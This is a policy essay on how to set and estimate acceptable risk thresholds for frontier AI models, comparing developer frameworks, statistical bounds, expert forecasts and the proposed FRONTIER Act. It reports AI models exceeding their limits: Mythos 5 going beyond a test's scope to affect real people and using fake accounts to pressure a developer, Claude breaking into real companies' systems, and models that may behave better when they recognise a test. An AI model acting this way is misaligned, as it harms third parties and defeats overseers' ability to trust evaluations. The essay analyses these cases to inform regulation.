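If a regulator tolerates an increase of 0.2 percentage points, the total risk it allows is 0.5%. That is halfway between the first two risks in the table, so the threshold is a success rate of about 15%. Above that rate, the developer needs safeguards. In the 2025 study, the pair of safeguards removed nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. If they did the same here, even a model that enabled half of novices to complete the tasks would add only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the developer could release it with both safeguards in place.

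This capability threshold rests on a stated risk, so anyone who disagrees with it can see which number to dispute. The tolerance is the easiest to challenge. An increase of 0.2 percentage points is 20,000 times the limit extended from HSE's criterion. If the regulator allowed only that limit, the threshold would be about five extra successful novices per million, too few for any trial to detect. Even if 15% of novices succeeded, a trial of Active Site's size would have only about an even chance of distinguishing that rate from 5%. A regulator that wants a testable threshold may have to tolerate far more risk than regulators accept from chemical plants.

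The choice of test matters almost as much. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that models would not match the top virologists on a virology test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the threshold had been a score on that test, o3 would have crossed it. If it had been 15% in Active Site's trial, models from the same summer would have been well below it. The laboratory trial is more convincing because it is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it is slow, and its result doesn't apply to the several generations of models that have appeared since it began.

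Because of problems like these, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company would also use expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having more than one layer of protection. This seems right while the estimates are so poor. But Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That gives up much of the advantage of setting a limit in advance.

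### What developers accept today

None of the main developers has published a derivation like this one as the basis for its thresholds. Their frameworks rely on adjectives, much like the laws that use "unreasonable".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It promises to maintain or improve its own current protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommended standard. The policy doesn't define "significantly", so readers can't tell whether the safeguards in the forecasting study, which left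 the risk a third higher than the baseline, would meet that standard.

Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The reports again express their conclusions mostly in adjectives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

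The Next Web's headline refers to a period of about eleven months when the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than the public, but a figure like the experts' 0.4% depends on the safeguards being switched on.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter in form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that Anthropic had aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. Anthropic then rewrote its threshold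 for novel biological weapons in May and its threshold for automated AI research in July.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects the company to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. This may produce sensible decisions while the people in charge are sensible, but outsiders can't use the published threshold to predict what the company will do.

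The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard would fit any level of danger. The standard is as circular as the SB 1047 sponsors' definition of an unreasonable risk, since a risk is sufficiently small when the company decides it is.

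In practice, both companies have acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a line. Anthropic later explained that it turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is a cautious way to read an ambiguous test, and it moves the threshold the companies act on below the written one, by an amount nobody has estimated.

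Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its 2025 framework, a model reaches the first biological level if it gives attackers who have low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm includes probability, so this wording comes closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind gives no figure. A governance body within the company judges whether the case for safety is adequate.

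Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, developed with the consultancy Concordia AI, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) left several biological abilities, including autonomous research, out of its evaluation because no standard benchmarks existed for them. An ability that nobody tests can't trigger a threshold, so its risk effectively counts as zero.

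Meta has instead publicized a measure of its safeguards. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 phrasings of a request would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The harm would depend on what the answer contained.

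The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, turns the same approach into a procedure. For each systemic risk, a signatory must normally define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may add risk estimates. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. SB 53 only requires a company to publish and follow its framework, whereas the code itself sets a condition for release, although the company still chooses the tiers and the margin.

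| Framework | What the developer must conclude | What supports the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | benefits justify the risks | a balance, struck by judgment |
| OpenAI | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | judgment |
| Google DeepMind | the case for safety is adequate | judgment |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | the model is below the red lines | test results, against lines set by judgment |
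| EU code of practice | risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | the developer's own criteria |

None of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

### Choosing the control group

The limit derived above applies to marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk. This is reasonable for public information. If anyone can find a protocol in a library, a model that repeats it adds no risk, so blocking it protects nobody. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

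The control group in Active Site's trial had the internet but no LLMs, so the trial measured the marginal effect of LLMs. Suppose a later trial finds that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 20% with the models already on sale and 25% with a new one. The new model adds 20 points over the internet alone, which crosses the 15% line, but only 5 points over the models already on sale, which its developer can call a modest step.

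If every developer measures the risk its model adds against its rivals' models, total risk rises gradually, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. Suppose the risk starts at the experts' baseline of 0.3% a year and each release adds the maximum allowed, 0.05 percentage points, to the risk from the models already available. After 24 releases, the risk is 1.5% a year. Ten companies each releasing two or three models a year could reach that in about a year. If the baseline stayed fixed at 0.3% with the same allowance, the second release would already exceed the limit.

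The problem can also arise in a single step. Two companies might each be about to release an equally capable model that would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. A terrorist needs only one of the models. Each company reasons that the other will release anyway, so its own model adds no risk. If both go ahead, the risk is five times as high, and each can truthfully say that holding back alone would not have prevented the increase. Koessler and colleagues suggest establishing causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the model, but by that test neither model counts as a cause. American courts have long faced the same difficulty in tort cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. They generally treat both fires as causes.

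Fixed baselines avoid this. SB 53's exclusion for public information is close to a fixed baseline, because information doesn't count as public just because another foundation model provides it. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel weapons, which compares what a team could do with Anthropic's model to what the same team could have done with, for example, the best models of 2023.

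But a fixed baseline can forbid a release that would add no risk. If a rival has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one protects nobody and denies users its benefits. Anthropic makes a similar argument for abandoning its unconditional commitment to pause, saying that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI has likewise reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the same revision as strengthening what "sufficiently minimize" requires.

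Anthropic limits its use of the marginal-risk argument. It must report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. If the industry's total risk is high and a marginal comparison plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, if necessary, when the company is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. When neither condition is met, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, but its policy does not require a delay. This includes a close race with one careless rival, where the marginal argument is most tempting.

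A regulator could hold the baseline fixed for both companies in the example and stop both releases, which would keep the risk at 0.3%. Neither company can do that alone, because each controls only its own model.

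## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

A regulator that wanted to hold the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% would need a way to estimate that risk. Learned Hand's formula, the British test and the F-N curve all require a probability. For chemical plants and car parts, engineers estimate it by counting past failures, modeling how a failure would happen, asking experts, or testing the product. People have tried all of these methods for AI, with less success.

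### Fifteen thousand quiet years

There has been no AI catastrophe to count, but a record without failures still says something. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So after *n* quiet years, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3 ÷ n

Under the *rule of three*, n years without an accident show with 95% confidence that its annual probability is below about 3/n. HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, so showing that an activity meets it would take about 15,000 years of comparable operation without such an accident. For 20,000 deaths, the limit extended from the same criterion is 1 in 2 million a year, which would take about 6 million years to show.

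A valve manufacturer can collect 15,000 years of operating data in one year by running 15,000 identical valves. An AI developer can't do the same with copies of a model, because the copies share their weights. A prompt that gets one copy to explain how to make a virus will probably work on all of them, so running a million copies is closer to one trial than to a million.

Pooling different models doesn't help much either. A market with 200 models would take 75 years to build up 15,000 model-years, and the sum is valid only if the models are equally risky and stay that way. Developers replace their models within months, usually with more capable ones, and the new capabilities might make them dangerous. Ten years without a catastrophe from models that could not design a virus would provide no evidence about the risk from one that can. Chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. Even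 if all of them counted as one unchanging product, the rule of three would exclude only average rates above three catastrophes every four years.

Counting conversations instead of years makes the risk look smaller without adding any evidence. A billion harmless conversations show only that the risk per conversation is below 3 in a billion. At a billion conversations a day, that limit still allows an average of nearly three catastrophes a day.

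Smaller failures do happen, so their frequency can be measured. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). But AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same for an ordinary customer.

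The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. It later found a fourth that the search had missed, then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger set includes many transcripts in which Claude had little chance to break into anything. Any such count also leaves out failures that monitoring did not detect.

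### The price of a ransomware attack

When there are too few failures to count, engineers break a failure into steps and estimate each one. This is how nuclear plants arrive at figures for accidents that have never happened. The most detailed attempt for AI so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top government hackers. For each one,

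expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers used a public catalog of hackers' methods to divide an attack's chance of success into steps. They first estimated every factor for attackers without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. This links a test score to a loss in dollars. They considered two levels of AI capability, one matching the best models of October 2025 and the other high enough to solve the hardest tasks.

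Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached supplied estimates for one scenario, in which a criminal group extorts a small or medium-sized business. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every factor and task, about 50 sets of figures. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them through the risk model.

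In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss, and a stronger AI raised it further. In the other two, the loss fell, partly because the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average.

Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimated increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed about the chance that each step succeeds, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities, such as how many criminals would try and how much they would take. The humans also disagreed with one another about quantities, and more so as the AI became more capable. Their distribution was so skewed that its average was above the middle half of the estimates. One expert gave a value that was a third of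 the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

Multiplying uncertain factors increases the uncertainty. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 9 in either direction when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when they are perfectly correlated. Righetti's estimate for an engineered epidemic ranges from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, which is about as wide as one would expect from this kind of calculation.

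Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish them because experts can more easily find out why they disagree about the number of attackers than why they disagree about "high risk". That is a fair reason, but the models pose a more awkward problem for regulators because they produce an average yearly loss. The same average could come from a million small thefts or from a small chance of the kind of single huge incident that SB 53 covers.

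Evidence is scarce even for ordinary cybercrime. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on rare, costly attacks, because many victims keep them secret. It adds that risk models built on past data quickly become obsolete as attackers adapt. For an AI model that escapes human control, there is no baseline. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that such risks are unprecedented, so early risk models must depend heavily on expert judgment. It notes that the NRC also consults experts about reactors, though those experts can use decades of data on pump and valve failures.

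### Superforecasters and worried experts

Experts also disagree, in a fairly consistent pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with specialists in AI risk in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity and in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The table gives median answers.

| Outcome caused by AI before 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
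| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years (2022) | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction (2022) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse (2024) | 0.12% | 20% |

The last row overstates the typical gap, because the organizers chose 22 people who were known to disagree. (The skeptical group was mostly superforecasters.) The organizers wanted to see whether discussion would bring the two sides together, and it barely did. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator discovering that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap.

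It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. Specialists know more about AI, but people who already expect a disaster are more likely to specialize in preventing one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025, which counts against both groups, but more against the superforecasters. Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help people. They expected 27% of novices with AI to finish Active Site's laboratory tasks, and only 5% did.

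Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was 5% among researchers asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. It was 10% among others asked about the same outcome happening because humans cannot control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely.

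The disagreement doesn't matter if both estimates are far above the acceptable limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 20% is about 1 in 350 a year and 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000. Stuart Russell's limit for extinction was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, so even the skeptics' figure is more than 1,500 times the upper end of his range. But a test that compares the risk with the cost of avoiding it could easily give opposite results for the two estimates, which differ by a factor of nearly 200. These forecasts also cover all AI for the rest of the century, while a regulator usually has to decide about one model now.

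### When a clean test means little

A developer can at least test a particular model for dangerous capabilities. If the model has none, estimating its risk doesn't require knowing how many terrorists there are. But the regulator wants to know what the model could do, which may be more than it did in the test.

Getting a model to show its full ability, called *elicitation*, takes good prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and money. Attackers may put more into all four than the testers did, so a model that fails a task might have passed with better elicitation. Passing a task proves that the model can do it, but once a model passes nearly every task, the test can't distinguish it from a far more capable one. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged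 that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models and partly because of information from Anthropic.

Developers have the same problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that by February 2026 most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative, and that the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research in the next report but seemed noticeably less sure of it, because the best task-based tests were saturated.

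A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, and that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of being evaluated.

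The two explanations imply very different risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals the tendency in 90% of the models that have it. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1%. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and don't show the tendency during it, the test reveals the tendency in only 45% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If all of them do this, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developer runs.

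Attackers adapt too, which undermines tests of safeguards. If testers make 15,000 attempts to get past a filter and all fail, the rule of three puts the success rate of such attempts below 1 in 5,000. That bound doesn't carry over to attackers, because they keep looking until something works rather than picking methods at random from the testers' list. Once they share a method that works, nearly every attempt may succeed.

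### METR's second opinion

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the fullest attempts to draw a conclusion from evidence of this kind. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, as of July, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

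Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

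That last doubt matters more than the agreement. If a method would return "low" whether the risk was low or high, its result should hardly change anyone's mind, as with the test that every dangerous model recognizes. The reviewers' reason for agreeing is also temporary. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had likewise agreed that risk was low partly because capabilities were limited, and the models have improved a great deal since. METR's tests had been unable to put a limit on the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report.

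Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also argues that training may just teach models to do well on the benchmarks. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce much more powerful systems quite suddenly.

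### One in a billion, if the argument is right

Suppose a developer nevertheless produces a careful safety report that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the risk *if the report's argument is sound*. The full risk is

(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

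Say there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then the risk is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's own estimate ten times smaller would change almost nothing.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

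Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider at less than 2 in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the gap did no harm, but nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analyzed the risk of black holes from a later collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small number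 is almost useless as an estimate of the total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is so much larger.

One objection is that uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, so it counts against anyone who claims to have proved that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Another objection is that no argument is perfectly certain, so this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would end the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to end the world. That reply doesn't help AI developers, because people can describe in some detail how a model might contribute to an epidemic.

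This argument implies that a strict numerical limit is hard for any developer to meet. Suppose a developer must meet the limit of 1 in 2 million for 20,000 deaths, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if its safety argument fails. The developer can meet the limit only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 arguments of that quality are flawed. No safety argument about AI has justified that much confidence. For example, any argument that relied on Anthropic's biological filters was partly wrong for the eleven months in which the filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

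A second, *independent* argument greatly reduces the risk. If each argument has a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk drops to about 1 in 10 million, well inside the limit. Anthropic's August report takes a similar approach, combining four arguments to conclude that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The arguments are based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used, and tests of the finished models. None of them alone supports more than "unlikely". If each had an independent 30% chance of missing such a model, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But a model that recognizes tests could defeat several of the arguments at once, because the clean record of earlier models also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists underestimating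 this ability, known as evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations.

The formula shows that a claim of 1 in a billion isn't credible, but it can't provide a better estimate without a figure for the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what this figure is for colliders. Lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million reduces the total in their example from 1 in a million to 2 in a billion. For AI, the superforecasters and the specialists disagree about a similar figure.

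### Deciding without an agreed number

Assessors who can't give a precise probability can give a range. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to use them when a decision can't be avoided, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on.

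If only part of the range is above the acceptable limit, though, the regulator still needs a rule for turning the range into a decision. The developer in the earlier example could spend $200 million on a three-month delay and halve the chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people. One expert might put that chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000. With a value of $10 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, the British test requires the delay if it costs no more than $100 million per death prevented.

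| Estimate used | Chance of attack | Cost per death prevented | Must the developer wait? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 1 in 1 million | $20 billion | no |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 32,000 | $630 million | no |
| Ordinary average | 1 in 2,000 | $40 million | yes |
| Higher | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | yes |

The two middle rows treat the experts equally. If each expert is equally likely to be correct, the ordinary average is the right one for expected harm, and it depends mostly on the more worried expert's figure. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, falls halfway between them in orders of magnitude, and forecasters often prefer it or something similar. The choice of average therefore decides whether the company loses $200 million. A legislature could settle this in advance by naming the average in the statute. The dispute would then be over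 which experts to include, because one extreme estimate can determine an ordinary average.

Regulators who distrust averages can use a *conservative bound*, a figure chosen to be higher than the true risk. This works when evidence supports the bound. For example, if a model fails at even the easiest steps of growing a virus after serious attempts to elicit its capabilities, a regulator can assume a pessimistic number of terrorists and still allow the model's release. But combining several pessimistic assumptions can greatly overstate the risk. In the earlier example of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, taking the top of every range gives 81 times the central estimate, though 9 times would be enough if the errors were independent.

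Without evidence for an upper limit, the bound can be as high as anyone can imagine. This allows what philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone can demand any precaution by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This is true of the specialists' forecasts for the century, but not necessarily of one model over three months. A conservative bound probably leads to good decisions about cheap safeguards, but for a release the decision will nearly always be to wait.

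Another response is to start with a rough estimate and update it as evidence comes in. A year without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence. Someone who initially thought the skeptics' estimate (1 in 64,000 a year) and the worried specialists' estimate (1 in 350) equally likely to be right would need about 800 such years to favor the skeptics by 10 to 1. Smaller incidents are much more informative. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts small, common disasters before trusting it about large ones. Cybersecurity has enough incidents to make this possible, so a regulator could publish a forecast of next year's AI-assisted break-ins and later check its accuracy. Nobody can do this for engineered pandemics, and people can disagree about what even well-documented incidents mean. Anthropic and AISI, for example, drew different lessons from much the same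 behavior.

That leaves rules that mention no probability, only an observable event that triggers a consequence. A capability threshold is one such rule, but its trigger can be hard to observe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for this work, yet it says in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

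Simpler events make better triggers for blocking a release. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better, but they agree that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people. If a rule had blocked release after any such incident until the developer fixed the cause and repeated the test, nobody would have needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to make the decision. People would still have to choose the triggers, and a bad choice could stop harmless models or miss dangerous ones, but they could debate that choice before a particular product and its revenue were at stake.

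A rule of this kind would also penalize the developer that looks hardest for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only after it searched transcripts that its first search had missed. If each discovery could stop a release, a company would have good reason not to search 481 million transcripts, so the rule would also have to require the search.

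## Weighing the costs and benefits of releasing a model

A rule that blocks a model after a listed incident does not account for what the public loses while the model is unavailable. The test in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) weighs those lost benefits against the risk of catastrophe. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

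### What has to outweigh what

The bill text from the US House of Representatives defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies the definition must consider the probability and magnitude of both. The natural reading is a comparison of two expected values, with the model's safeguards in place:

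expected benefits > expected catastrophic harm

The bill doesn't require anyone to convert either side into money, and it doesn't specify whose benefits count.

The comparison also sets a minimum size for risks but not for benefits. Under SB 53's definition, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model that caused a thousand separate accidents, each killing 40 people and causing no other harm, would pose no catastrophic risk under this definition, while every hour it saved an office worker would count as a benefit. Benefits also need only be "anticipated", while a risk must be "foreseeable and material", which may be harder to show.

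Congress intended a similar balance in the original TSCA. Legal Planet's *The Unreasonable Risk of TSCA Reform* (2015) quotes the legislative history, which weighs the probability and severity of harm against the effect of a *proposed regulation* on the availability of a chemical's benefits, taking substitutes into account. If a safer solvent does the same job, the public loses little from a ban on the dangerous one, however useful it is. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention substitutes. A developer could therefore count everything people do with its model as a benefit, even if last year's model would have done nearly all of it.

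### A balance without a penalty

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the balance as the benchmark for the licensed outside verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire. But failing the balance would not in itself break the law. The fines in that part of the bill are for procedural failures, such as denying a verifier access or not filing a report. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending" one, and that test does not include benefits. So a developer might keep selling a model that fails the balance if the danger isn't imminent, and the Secretary might suspend one that passes.

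Most published reactions have been favorable and focused on other parts of the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The supporters it quotes discuss audits, verification and the override of state laws, but not how to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard, but describes that standard as adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk and doesn't mention a model's benefits.

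In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that AI companies would do the cost-benefit analysis on releasing a high-risk model themselves, despite their strong incentive to release it. ARI is right that the companies would make the first decision. A verifier would review their work, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

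The bill has moved slowly since July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee to add language on containing models and vote on the bill in September. LegiScan's record that month showed no action after the referral to two committees. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the definition may still change. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

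### Why a useful model could skip a cheap safeguard

The British test of gross disproportion compares the cost of each safeguard with the risk it would remove, while the FRONTIER Act's definition compares the benefits of the whole model with its risk. Under the Act, a developer has done enough once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if another safeguard would cost almost nothing. A developer that has adopted every practicable safeguard passes the British test, provided the remaining risk is below the upper limit, but would fail the American one if its model were nearly useless. A legislature could avoid both results by requiring developers to pass both tests.

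The definition also has no disproportion factor, so a model with expected benefits of $1.01 billion and an expected harm of $1 billion would pass. This leaves no room for error in the estimates, most of which the developer supplies. If the developer overstates the benefits threefold and understates the risk threefold, a model whose true risk is eight times its true benefits will pass.

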